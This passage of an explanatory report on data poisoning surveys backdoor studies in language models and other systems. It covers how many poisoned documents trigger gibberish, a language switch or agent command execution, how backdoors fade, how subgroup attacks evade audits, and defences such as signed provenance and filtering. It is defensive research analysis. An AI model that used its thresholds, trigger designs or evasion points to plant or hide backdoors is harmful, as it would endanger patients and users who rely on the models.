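The same number of poisoned documents affected models of different sizes somewhat differently. In the charts Anthropic published with the study, 250 documents raised the smallest model's perplexity by about 240 and the other three models' by roughly 400 to 500. The smallest model was also the last to learn the backdoor, about three-quarters of the way through training. The larger models were, if anything, slightly easier to poison. With 500 documents, the curves for all four sizes nearly overlap.

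### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

Gibberish is easy to teach, so Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they took a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training with poisoned passages mixed in. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned passages the model had seen, and little on the share.

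The amount of clean text that came first also made little difference. Versions of Pythia that had already processed 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of clean text all learned the backdoor from about four entirely poisoned batches. Each batch held 1,024 passages, so this took about 4,100 poisoned passages, far more than 250.

Part of the reason may be how many poisoned passages the team put in each batch. The training program adjusts the model's parameters once per batch, using the average error across its passages. When the team put more poisoned passages into each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suggest that a backdoor takes a certain number of successive adjustments, and that 500 poisoned passages in one batch contribute to only one. This won't help a defender much, because pages from the web normally end up scattered across many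 batches.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern with smaller numbers. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the attack success rate. The researchers fitted an equation to these runs, where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

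attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−(0.86^β))

By this equation, an attacker who wants an 80% success rate needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Clean data does dilute the poison, but the attacker needs only about four more examples when the dataset is a hundred times larger. The researchers warn that other equations could fit the same results, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

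They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make the model switch to German in over 80% of cases where the trigger appeared, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

A larger set of fine-tuning runs supports the main finding, but these runs needed many more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to train a backdoor into Qwen3-4B, a small open model, that would make an AI agent misuse one of its software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when those examples were nearly half of the data. With about 1,000 or more, most runs succeeded.

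In these runs, clean examples helped keep the backdoor hidden. With too few of them, the model also misbehaved without the trigger, so a tester could catch the problem without knowing the trigger.

### Why clean data dilutes a trigger so little

The spam filter from the beginning helps explain this. The attacker who wanted "invoice" to look like spam could never push its score above 0.85, because 18% of the company's legitimate mail contained the word. If the attacker had instead used an invented word that appears in no legitimate mail, h would be 0 and the formula would give a score of 1, whether the company had received a thousand legitimate messages or a million.

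A rare trigger is like the invented word. Clean documents don't contain it, so adding a million more gives the model no examples of how to behave properly when it appears. The analogy is imperfect because a neural network stores everything it learns in the same parameters, so clean text can interfere with what the model learned from the poisoned data.

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) work out a related result for a model simple enough to solve exactly. They call the poisoned share of the data π and the trigger's strength α, meaning how far the trigger moves an input away from normal ones. If the model can only combine features fixed in advance, success depends on π × α², so an attacker using a hundredth as much poison needs a trigger ten times as strong.

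But if the model can learn new features, one of them comes to detect the trigger, and success depends on π × α⁴. The same reduction in the poisoned share then requires a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. Small image classifiers showed a similar gap. The theory fits the finding that a tiny share of poisoned data can be enough, but it isn't a test on language models, and the share still affects success in the theory.

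If the spam-filter analogy is right, share should matter more when the clean data contradicts the poison. The Nightshade results fit this, since the number of altered dog pictures needed grew with the number of clean dog pictures. So do some experiments on facts. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports what happened when researchers continued the pretraining of language models on text that contradicted things they already knew. When a tenth of the text was false, the models preferred the false answer 5–9% of the time. When half was false, they did so 27–33% of the time, and it took a share of 90% or more to get past 55%. (In a dataset of fixed size, a larger share also means more false documents, so these figures alone can't prove that share is what counts.)

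Teaching a model a false fact also seems to take more documents than teaching it a simple trigger. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), which used fine-tuning, false facts typically took hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and implausible ones needed more. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a test in which researchers taught Qwen3-8B 40 false facts at once. The model's rate of belief was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500, so most of the increase came within the first 100 documents per fact.

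Even in fine-tuning, an attack's success can depend on more than the number of poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested a different kind of attack and found that mixing in clean data can weaken it.

### How a backdoor fades

Further training on clean data can partly remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia until the German backdoor worked almost every time, then continued training it on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, and they couldn't determine why.

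In another run, which received five batches of poison near the end of pretraining, the backdoor's success declined roughly logarithmically. Each doubling of the clean training reduced it by about the same amount, so it fell quickly at first and much more slowly later. The backdoor still worked to some extent when the run ended.

Fine-tuning on clean data removed more of the backdoor. When the team put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Training aimed directly at the bad behaviour can remove it with far fewer examples, although backdoors sometimes survive safety training.

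The 72-model experiment did not measure any of this. The team spread the poisoned documents throughout pretraining, so the models kept training on the trigger until near the end. The team also tested the models without turning them into chatbots.

### Can 250 documents permanently corrupt any model?

Reports of the study simplified its findings. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* said this was true "regardless of model size". Two of the researchers, Davies and Gal (2025), similarly wrote "regardless of model size or training data volume" in a summary with the same title as the paper. The popular claim that 250 documents can permanently corrupt any AI model goes only a little further, but the experiment does not support it.

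The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are far larger. Real developers may also use much more data for a model of a given size. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, the full training run for OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, uses about 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 300 per parameter. The 72 models used at most about 40. The number of poisoned documents needed may well stay constant at that scale, since it showed no sign of rising across a twentyfold range of model sizes, but nobody has published a test.

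The behaviour was also harmless. Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and low-stakes, and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex behaviours such as writing insecure code. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a later study, suggests that complex behaviours can take much more poisoned data. The researchers poisoned the pretraining of models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, then trained them on clean data to work as agents that operate a computer. The backdoor made an agent issue a command chosen by the attacker, which could give the attacker control of the user's machine.

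With 0.1% of the data poisoned and a trigger that could appear in a user's ordinary request, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The figure was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string, the largest model's figure was 10.5%.

The team then tested the rare string with less poison. At 0.0005% of the data, or 2,500 documents, the largest model issued the command on just 1.4% of the prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the 72-model experiment. The 1.4% is a rough figure because it comes from a single training run.

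In every version of the same experiment, larger models were more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, though they couldn't afford to test this. They also trained all three sizes of model on the same 100 billion tokens, so their results, like those of Zhang and colleagues, can't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data.

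Souly and colleagues also put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves. A real attacker has to get them there, which Anthropic argues is the main obstacle. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely a comment planted on a web page is to reach a training set, using saved copies of pages to avoid harming real sites. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages in a large sample from Common Crawl. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed an open developer's data filters. The chance of all three is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

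At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million and think that automated commenting could reach that many. The attacker may need more pages than they estimate, since many sites block automated comments in ways that a saved page doesn't reveal. Other developers' filters may also let through more or less poisoned text. Still, "just 250 documents" counts only the poisoned documents that must reach the dataset, and the attacker may have to submit several hundred times as many.

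The study contains no evidence that poisoning works "permanently", and its experiments on clean training suggest that it doesn't. Other results are mixed. Graf and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training data to make models favour one brand over a rival. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the promoted brand 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary fine-tuning, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%, and larger models kept less of the preference than smaller ones. Hu and colleagues' backdoor, by contrast, survived fine-tuning better in larger models. The difference may be because ordinary fine-tuning data includes many opinions and comparisons, which can overwrite a preference, but never includes the backdoor's trigger.

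### Why 100 is not a safe limit

A dataset with fewer than 100 poisoned documents isn't necessarily safe either. The team tried only 100, 250 and 500, so the threshold for its attack could lie anywhere between 100 and 250. Anthropic's charts suggest it is near the bottom of that range for the larger models. In the runs with more than 100 poisoned documents, the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models started to produce gibberish after seeing only about 100 to 125 of them, which is about where the 100-document runs ended.

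The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also depends on the training settings. When Souly and colleagues varied GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, the number needed for 80% success ranged from 20 to 90. An attacker usually can't choose the learning rate, but a defender who doesn't know its effect could badly misjudge the risk.

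Some fine-tuning attacks need even fewer examples. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested attacks that slant a model's answers on one kind of task without changing its answers on others. Ten poisoned examples, which made up 1% of the training set, gave an average success rate of 38.8% across 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. In 11 of the 12, at least one version of the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. Larger models were not consistently safer or more vulnerable.

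The known thresholds range from about ten examples to several thousand, depending on the behaviour, the stage of training and the settings. A defender can't use any one of these as a limit, but can work out how many examples a single person could supply. The imaginary hospital fine-tunes its chatbot on 4,000 sample answers from 12 agency writers, or about 330 each. One writer's answers would be more than enough for the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo and in *PoisonForge*, but too few for the one in *SilentCall*.

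The hospital's nurse checks one answer in 20. If a writer plants 50 bad answers, the chance that the nurse catches none of them is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the writer plants ten, the chance is about 60%. Both figures assume the nurse would recognise a bad answer on sight.

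## Judging the harm to people from a poisoned model

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs is a poor measure of the harm it does. The attack that used 250 documents to make models write gibberish would mostly annoy people, while a few hundred false records in a hospital's training data could delay patients' diagnoses. To decide which systems to protect first, a defender has to estimate what would happen to people if an attack worked.

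### Five questions about harm

| Question | Lower concern | Higher concern |
|---|---|---|
| How severe is one error? | A patient repeats a blood test | A patient dies |
| How many people does it reach? | One clinic's patients | Users of every product built on the model |
| How long could it stay hidden? | Staff see the result the same day | The result takes years to appear |
| Can anyone undo it? | The bank refunds a charge | A cancer has spread |
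| Does it fall on one group? | Errors are spread evenly | Nearly all the errors hit one group |

Severity is a matter of judgement, but a defender can estimate the number of people harmed by multiplying:

people harmed = decisions per year × share targeted × share where an error matters × extra error rate × share of errors nobody catches × years hidden

The extra error rate is the poisoned model's error rate minus that of a clean one.

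Combining all five answers into a single score would let a small reach cancel out a fatal error. An attack that kills ten people and one that overcharges ten thousand need different responses, even if a formula gives them the same score.

An attack on one group is unfair, and it's also easier to hide, because most reports on a model's performance give averages for everybody.

### A scan model that fails one group

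A hypothetical model reads 200,000 scans a year, 1% of which show disease. An attacker targets a group that makes up 2% of the patients. That group has 4,000 scans a year, about 40 of which show disease, and the poisoned model misses 60% of those. If a clean model would have caught them all, and no doctor notices the errors, about 24 people a year are harmed.

The model's sensitivity, the share of diseased scans it catches, falls by 24 in 2,000, or 1.2 percentage points. Its accuracy over all 200,000 scans falls by only about 0.01 points. If a clean model caught 90% of the 2,000 diseased scans, its yearly sensitivity would typically vary by about 0.7 points by chance, so a fall of 1.2 points would be easy to dismiss as chance. A random test set of 5,000 scans wouldn't help much either, because on average it would contain one diseased scan from the targeted group.

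A cruder attack could easily harm fewer people than the attack on the small group. A model that missed half of all disease would miss it in about 19 people a week, but the radiologists would probably notice within a week or two. The attack on the small group would harm 72 people if it stayed hidden for three years.

Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, ran an experiment much like this example, using a public collection of 26,684 chest X-rays. They picked one group of patients at a time, by age, sex or both, and changed some of that group's training labels from "pneumonia" to "no finding", leaving the images unchanged. Depending on the model, they relabelled 5% to 100% of the group's pneumonia cases. They then tested each model on correctly labelled X-rays.

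Relabelling three-quarters of the women's cases made the model miss significantly more pneumonia in women, with no significant change in its overall performance. The same happened with patients under 20, who made up only 6% of the training images, or about 1,070. The attack had to relabel only some of those images that showed pneumonia. The bias against women also appeared when the team tested the model on two other hospital collections, so a poisoned model wouldn't necessarily pass a test on outside data.

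One of the results shows how a fairness audit can miss the harm from poisoning. The clean model missed a smaller share of pneumonia cases in under-20s than in patients overall. As the team relabelled more of the young patients' cases, this advantage shrank and then reversed, so at some point their miss rate matched the average. An auditor who compared the group with patients overall at that point would find no gap, although the attack had already made the model worse for the young patients. To detect the harm, the auditor would need to know how well an earlier, clean version had served the same group.

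Kulkarni and colleagues detected the attack by counting missed cases in each group, so they go too far in calling it undetectable. They also couldn't reliably tell whether women or men were more vulnerable, because women were more vulnerable with one kind of neural network and less vulnerable with two others.

### Wrong doses and false medical facts

An early experiment on medical harm involved warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause dangerous bleeding. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) poisoned a simple model that predicts a patient's dose from details such as age and genetic makeup. Adding 8% malicious records changed the predicted dose by about 75% for half the patients.

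This was a laboratory study, though Hershkovitz lists it among the prominent real-world cases of data poisoning and describes the changes to the data as small. Invented patients made up 8% of the training set, which is a large share. Doctors also check warfarin's effect with regular blood tests, which would expose many wrong doses within days. Judged by the five questions, the error is severe but unlikely to stay hidden for long.

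A chatbot's false medical advice may get no such check. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. They found that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors.

According to the study's supplement, the team used an AI model to write 50,000 false medical articles, averaging 600 tokens each, for less than $100. The team's larger model, with 4 billion parameters, trained on 104.7 billion tokens. About 1,750 such articles would make up 0.001% of that data and cost under $4 to write. To measure the harm, the researchers gave the models openings such as the name of a treatment followed by "risks", and reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages by hand.

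Most of the medical material in The Pile comes from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, which is hard for an outsider to corrupt. But a significant amount comes from Common Crawl, which an attacker can corrupt with just a web page.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, one of which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The questions cover the whole of medicine, so false information about a handful of topics would affect few of the answers. A model taking the exam also chooses from a list, while a patient reads whatever the model writes. Models this small probably do little better than guessing on a licensing exam, so their scores could not fall much. The result is a good reason not to treat exam scores as a safety test, but a benchmark might still reveal the same attack on a much stronger model.

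The researchers trained their own models from scratch and did not poison any commercial model. Their hospital, NYU Langone, nevertheless describes the attack as injecting misinformation into popular models such as GPT-4.

Alber and colleagues also built a check on a model's answers that works whether or not anyone suspects poisoning. GPT-4 first breaks an answer into three-part claims, such as a drug, the word "treats" and a disease. A program then looks for each claim, allowing for synonyms, in a knowledge graph, which is a table of 416,302 accepted relationships among 21,706 medical concepts. The program treats any claim that matches none of these relationships as suspect.

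The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught (R) with the share of flagged content that is harmful (P), was 85.7%. Since F1 = 2PR / (P + R), P was about 80%, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. Where harmful answers are rarer than in the test, a larger share of the flags will be false. The check would also flag a sound new treatment that the graph doesn't yet include, and it can't catch an answer that leaves out a vital warning, because there is no claim to look up. NYU Langone says the check runs on consumer-grade hardware, but the version in the study's main experiments relied on GPT-4, which runs on OpenAI's servers.

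A single false fact could seriously harm a patient. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) give the example of a chatbot that raises the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol) to a level that can damage the liver. In another example, it calls aspirin safe for all children, although aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness, in a child who has had flu or chickenpox. Han and colleagues planted false facts by editing a model's parameters directly, which is model poisoning rather than data poisoning, but the danger to a patient who believed the answer would be the same.

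### Models that hospitals train together

When hospitals train a model jointly through federated learning, bad data from one can affect the others. In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) simulated four centres training a model that turns MRI scans into synthetic CT scans. Doctors use CT scans to calculate radiotherapy doses, and a good synthetic one can spare the patient an extra scan. The researchers replaced some or all of one centre's training images with random noise, then measured the damage at the other three and at a fifth hospital outside the training.

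CT scanners record density in Hounsfield units, on a scale where air is −1,000 and water is 0. With clean data, the average error at the fifth hospital and three of the training centres was between 87 and 119 units. When the remaining centre, which had the most patients, supplied pure noise, the error at those four rose to between 740 and 790. The images no longer had any recognisable structure, so it's unlikely that anyone would plan a patient's treatment from them.

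A weaker attack may be worse for patients. When noise made up only 10% of the same centre's images, the average error at the fifth hospital rose from 107 to 121 units. Raggio and colleagues warn that such a change may look like ordinary variation between centres, pass a routine quality check, and carry over into the dose calculation. Combining the centres' updates by their median instead of their average undid most of the damage from heavy noise, but helped less consistently at 10%. The team studied only 102 patients and measured errors in the images, not in the doses. Random noise would also probably do less harm than errors that an attacker has designed to hurt someone.

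Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026), in *Secure yet fragile*, tested backdoors in a medical image classifier that five simulated sites trained together. They tried several ways of combining the sites' work. With plain averaging, the backdoor had an attack success rate of 99.9% on images of bowel tissue and 100% on images of kidney cells.

These figures are less alarming given the clean accuracy, which collapsed from 84.7% to 18.7% on bowel tissue, a drop any hospital would notice. On kidney cells it fell from 59.0% to the same value, 32.1%, at all three attack strengths. These numbers could come from a broken model that gives every picture the attacker's label, with or without the trigger, rather than from one with a hidden backdoor.

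The results for FedProx, a method that keeps each site's model close to the shared one, are more worrying. The attack was well hidden in two of the three datasets. On bowel tissue, clean accuracy stayed at about 76%, and the backdoor worked on 51–56% of the images with the trigger. On kidney cells, accuracy fell by only one to three points, and the backdoor worked on nearly 100% of those images. On the third dataset, CT images of organs, accuracy fell by 11 to 15 points.

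Other research suggests that joint training can also weaken an attack. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, cites experiments in which flipped labels did little harm because averaging across sites diluted them. It also describes filters that cut the success of attacks to almost nothing without lowering accuracy on clean data. The danger that joint training adds seems to depend heavily on how the coordinator combines the updates.

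### How long an attack might stay hidden

Most of the experiments described so far don't show how long an attack would last in a working hospital. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) estimate this in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, but their paper combines two very different kinds of material.

Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 studies published between 2019 and 2025 and conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare AI system, whatever the size of the dataset, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. Many of the experiments they rely on had nothing to do with healthcare. Their evidence on radiology and pathology, for example, comes mainly from standard collections of everyday photographs. The review therefore shows only that the kinds of model hospitals use can be poisoned in a laboratory.

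The other part consists of eight hypothetical scenarios, which the researchers label as projections and "not documented incidents". In one, an insider adds 250 to 300 poisoned images to a million and makes a model overlook pneumonia in certain groups. In another, someone alters past records to bias a system that allocates organs for transplant. The researchers rate their confidence as "medium" for five scenarios and "low" for three. None is rated "high", which they reserve for scenarios directly supported by studies relevant to healthcare.

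The detection times in these scenarios are expert guesses. Abtahi and colleagues estimate 3 to 6 months for a rigged operating-room schedule, 6 to 12 months for the pneumonia model, more than a year for a jointly trained model, and 3 to 5 years for organ transplants. The paper's abstract lists a delay of 6 to 12 months among its results, so readers could easily mistake it for a measurement, but the conclusions give 12 to 24 months or more.

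The reasons given for expecting long delays are more convincing than the numbers. If a model fails one ethnic group, the failures may look like the unequal care that the group already receives. The results of a bad transplant decision take years to appear, and there are too few transplants for a pattern to stand out quickly. When many hospitals buy the same poisoned model, each sees only a few of the errors. US and European rules allow hospitals to analyse records for security purposes, but most avoid doing it on a large scale for fear of breaking privacy law.

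Ordinary AI errors also make poisoning harder to notice. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 summarised 100 emergency visits, and only 33% of the summaries were free of errors. In another test, it recognised 80 drug interactions where standard software found 280. Nobody had poisoned GPT-4 for these tests. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but as long as staff expect some, a few deliberate ones won't seem strange.

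A defender can use the estimates as a starting point for asking who would see the outcome of a wrong answer from each system, and when. A pharmacist may notice a wrong dose the same afternoon, but a missed early cancer may go unnoticed until the patient returns two years later. By then, nobody may think to ask which version of the model read the scan.

### Loans, fraud, malware and code

Financial harm is easier to reverse than harm to health. The researchers who attacked the warfarin model also attacked one that predicts interest rates on loans, using records from a real lending company. Suppose a poisoned model adds two percentage points to the rates of 5,000 borrowers who owe $10,000 each. Each borrower would overpay by about $200 a year, for a total of about $1 million a year. The lender can refund that money if it has kept its records, but it can't easily help someone who was refused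 a mortgage and missed the chance to buy a house.

A thief can poison a bank's fraud detector with the payments it fails to catch. In *Fraud Detection under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) simulated a thief who makes fraudulent payments designed to look normal. The bank records the payments its detector misses as legitimate and later retrains the detector on them, so it gradually learns to accept that kind of payment. In tests on data from real banks, the attack worked even when the thief knew very little about the system. Victims usually notice the missing money and complain, and each complaint corrects a label, which shortens the time the attack can stay hidden.

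Malware filters affect far more people, since one security company may protect millions of computers. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who submits harmless programs containing a particular pattern to the public feeds that security companies use to train their filters. The companies correctly label the programs harmless, and their filters learn to treat the pattern as a sign of safety. The attacker then adds the pattern to malware to get it past the filters. The attack worked on filters for Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps. A company can retrain its filter once it discovers the problem, but retraining won't bring back files that criminals have already stolen or destroyed.

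With AI-written code, harm depends on whether the programmer accepts a bad suggestion. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh et al., 2024) tested this by giving 30 professional developers three programming tasks. Those who used a poisoned assistant similar to ChatGPT were more likely to write insecure code than those who used a simpler code-completion tool or no tool at all. The study is small, but it is one of the few to measure what a poisoned model leads people to do, and not just what the model produces. Replacing the model doesn't remove the insecure code, which stays in the finished software until someone finds and fixes it.

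### Unequal treatment of dialects

A backdoor's trigger can be a dialect that people use every day. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) used African American Vernacular English (AAVE). They fine-tuned two small Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on a mix of ordinary questions and answers and invented questions in AAVE, each paired with an abusive reply based on a racist stereotype.

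They then asked the models the same questions in AAVE and in Standard American English, and scored the replies with a program that detects toxic language. When about 40 of the roughly 4,000 examples in a dataset (1%) were poisoned, the smaller model's replies to AAVE became markedly more toxic, while its replies to Standard American English barely changed. The effect was stronger in the larger model. In a second evaluation, they used GPT-4o as the judge and found that the stereotypes appeared disproportionately in replies to AAVE and included portrayals of Black people as criminal or unintelligent.

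Programs that detect toxic language sometimes rate harmless African American Vernacular English (AAVE) as offensive, so a model's absolute toxicity scores are less reliable than a comparison between its clean and poisoned versions. A chatbot wrote the AAVE in the training examples, and real speakers may write differently.

For the people affected, this attack rates badly on nearly all five questions. AAVE speakers set it off just by writing normally, so the attacker doesn't have to get a trigger into anyone's messages, and all the abuse falls on that one group. A company whose testers all write Standard American English could release the model without seeing a bad reply. Users would soon notice the insults, but a subtler version that gave AAVE speakers shorter or less helpful answers might go unreported, because each user sees only their own conversation.

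Clean models already treat people unequally. Artsi and colleagues describe a study of nine language models in which labelling a patient as LGBTQIA+ led the models to suggest a mental health assessment six to seven times more often than was clinically justified. An auditor who finds a gap between groups therefore can't conclude that an attacker caused it. Patients need the gap fixed whatever the cause, and the hospital can start before it knows what the cause is.

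### Has anyone been hurt?

There is no well-documented public case of an injury or financial loss that investigators traced to training-data poisoning. Hershkovitz's four representative cases don't include one. Two are the Tay chatbot and the Pravda network, and the other two are researchers' demonstrations, the research on altering Wikipedia and LAION and the warfarin study. Abtahi and colleagues likewise write about acting before theoretical weaknesses turn into "documented clinical disasters".

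To trace an injury to poisoning, an investigator would need the training data, the version of the model that gave the answer, and a clean model for comparison. They would also have to show that a doctor relied on the answer, that a better answer would have changed the outcome, and that somebody had corrupted the data on purpose. Few hospitals keep enough records for even half of this. A trained model also gives no citation for something it learned from poisoned data. The error was easier to trace when DuckDuckGo's search summary falsely reported Donald Trump's death, because anyone could follow the citation to the fake article.

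The lack of known cases proves little about how many harmful attacks have happened. If each attack had a 5% chance of being traced and made public, the chance that none had come to light would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, after ten attacks and 0.6% after a hundred. The lack of known cases would be strong evidence against a hundred attacks but hardly any evidence against ten. Nobody knows the real chance of tracing an attack, though. If it were 1%, there would be a 37% chance that even a hundred attacks had all stayed unknown.

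The lack of confirmed cases also doesn't suggest that hidden attacks are common. Someone who takes every missing case as proof of the attackers' skill could never be shown wrong. Researchers and journalists have good reason to look for a first confirmed victim, and criminals have simpler ways to make money, such as stealing passwords or planting a web page that a chatbot will read the same day. Attackers have tried to poison working systems, including Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal, but few may have tried it against systems where an error could injure someone.

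## Screening data and limiting what any one source can do

Most precautions against data poisoning also catch honest mistakes, so a defender can justify them without knowing how likely an attack is. The order of the precautions matters. An organisation first records where its data came from and restricts who can change it, then filters the data, and then trains its model in a way that limits the effect of any corrupted data the filter missed.

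### Signed records and fixed copies

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance recommends recording data's provenance (where it came from, who changed it and when) in a ledger that people can add to but not edit, in which everyone signs the changes they make.

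Both the ledger and the signatures depend on cryptographic hashes, the same kind of fingerprint that dataset maintainers now publish for their images. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a number usually written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same number.

A pharmacist's software signs a dosing sheet by computing the sheet's hash and combining it with the pharmacist's secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the pharmacist's key signed this exact file. Each entry in the ledger includes the hash of the previous one, so an administrator who alters an entry from March must also rewrite every later entry, and will still be caught if someone else kept a copy of the latest hash.

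The NSA advises developers to check the database's signature at the start of every training run, and to stop the run and audit the whole database if the check fails. Anyone who permanently alters an item, for example by cropping a picture, should save the result as a new entry and keep the original.

A file can have a valid signature and still contain false data. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, issued by New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ) and seven partner agencies, including the NSA, notes that hashes can't reveal changes made before publication. A dishonest agency writer could sign 50 bad sample answers, and every signature would pass. But once the hospital discovered one of them, it could use the signatures to find that writer's other answers instead of throwing out all 4,000.

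### Delays, quarantine and limits on each source

Holding back recent changes gives people time to notice a bad one. Carlini and colleagues suggested this delay for Wikipedia's snapshots, along with shuffling. The NSA endorses both remedies but concedes that neither helps against an edit that looks valid to a human reviewer.

The imaginary hospital could hold every changed leaflet for two days and show the change to a second employee before the chatbot copies it. This would also delay urgent corrections, such as a drug recall, so the hospital would need a faster route for emergencies, with two named people to approve each use.

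The agencies supplemented their May 2025 joint guidance in March 2026 with advice on quarantining data from outside an organisation, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's list of changes to the guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). They advise organisations to keep such data on an isolated system, run automatic tests on it, and move it to internal systems only if it passes.

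Limiting how much each person can contribute takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to recognise poisoned data. If the hospital accepted at most 100 sample answers from each writer, a dishonest writer could plant no more than 100, but the hospital would need 40 writers instead of 12. A weekly limit on ratings would hinder a rival clinic with a few accounts, but it would also exclude some ratings from the chronically ill patients who use the chatbot most.

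The open web has no accounts to limit. The NSA suggests relying on agreement between sites, for instance by accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many of them. An attacker can fake this agreement by buying lapsed domains, which Carlini and colleagues found to be cheap. The rule would also exclude legitimate material that appears on only one site, such as the only online dictionary of a small language.

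The NSA advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they can't check it properly. Most of these organisations use someone else's model anyway, and the NSA recommends that they ask the supplier to certify that the model wasn't trained on any known compromised data. The word "known" greatly weakens this certification, because a supplier that never checked its data could honestly sign it.

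### Four kinds of filter

Removing duplicates is usually the easiest filter to run. Hashes find exact copies, and comparing short runs of words finds near copies. If two leaflets each contain 200 different five-word runs and share 180 of them, they contain 220 different runs between them. The overlap is 180 out of 220, or 82%, so a program with an 80% threshold would keep only one leaflet.

An outlier filter measures a property of each sample, such as length, use of rare words or perplexity, and removes samples far from the typical value. It would probably catch the poisoned documents in the 72-model experiment because they ended in random tokens.

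A developer can check labels by training a second model on part of the data and seeing where its predictions disagree with the labels on the rest. This works well against crude label changes if a human expert reviews the disputed samples.

The most elaborate filters compare a model's internal responses to samples. Each layer of a neural network turns a sample into a list of numbers, called activations. Activation clustering takes the samples that share a label and groups them by these numbers. Suppose an attacker has taken images of stop signs with a yellow square on them and labelled them as speed limit signs. The network may respond to these images differently from real speed limit signs, so they form a small group of their own. A related method, spectral signatures, finds the direction in which the responses vary most and removes the samples that lie farthest along it.

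| Filter | Poison it can catch | Poison that passes | Honest data it may remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | One text posted on 300 sites | The same claim in 300 different wordings | Standard warnings that hospitals copy word for word |
| Finding outliers | Random characters | Fluent prose | Poems, tables, dialects and small languages |
| Checking labels | A pneumonia X-ray marked "no finding" | Correctly labelled samples | Unusual cases that a specialist labelled correctly |
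| Comparing internal responses | Images with the same patch and the same false label | Poison with no trigger or shared label | Rare subgroups within a label |

A developer who wants to use agreement between sites has to count the copies of a text before deleting them.

### Why plausible poison passes

Filters check samples for faults, but a poisoned sample may not have any. The poisoned messages containing "invoice" really were spam, and the programs that Severi and colleagues used to mislead malware filters really were harmless. The harm came from a pattern across many correct examples, which no check of a single example could reveal.

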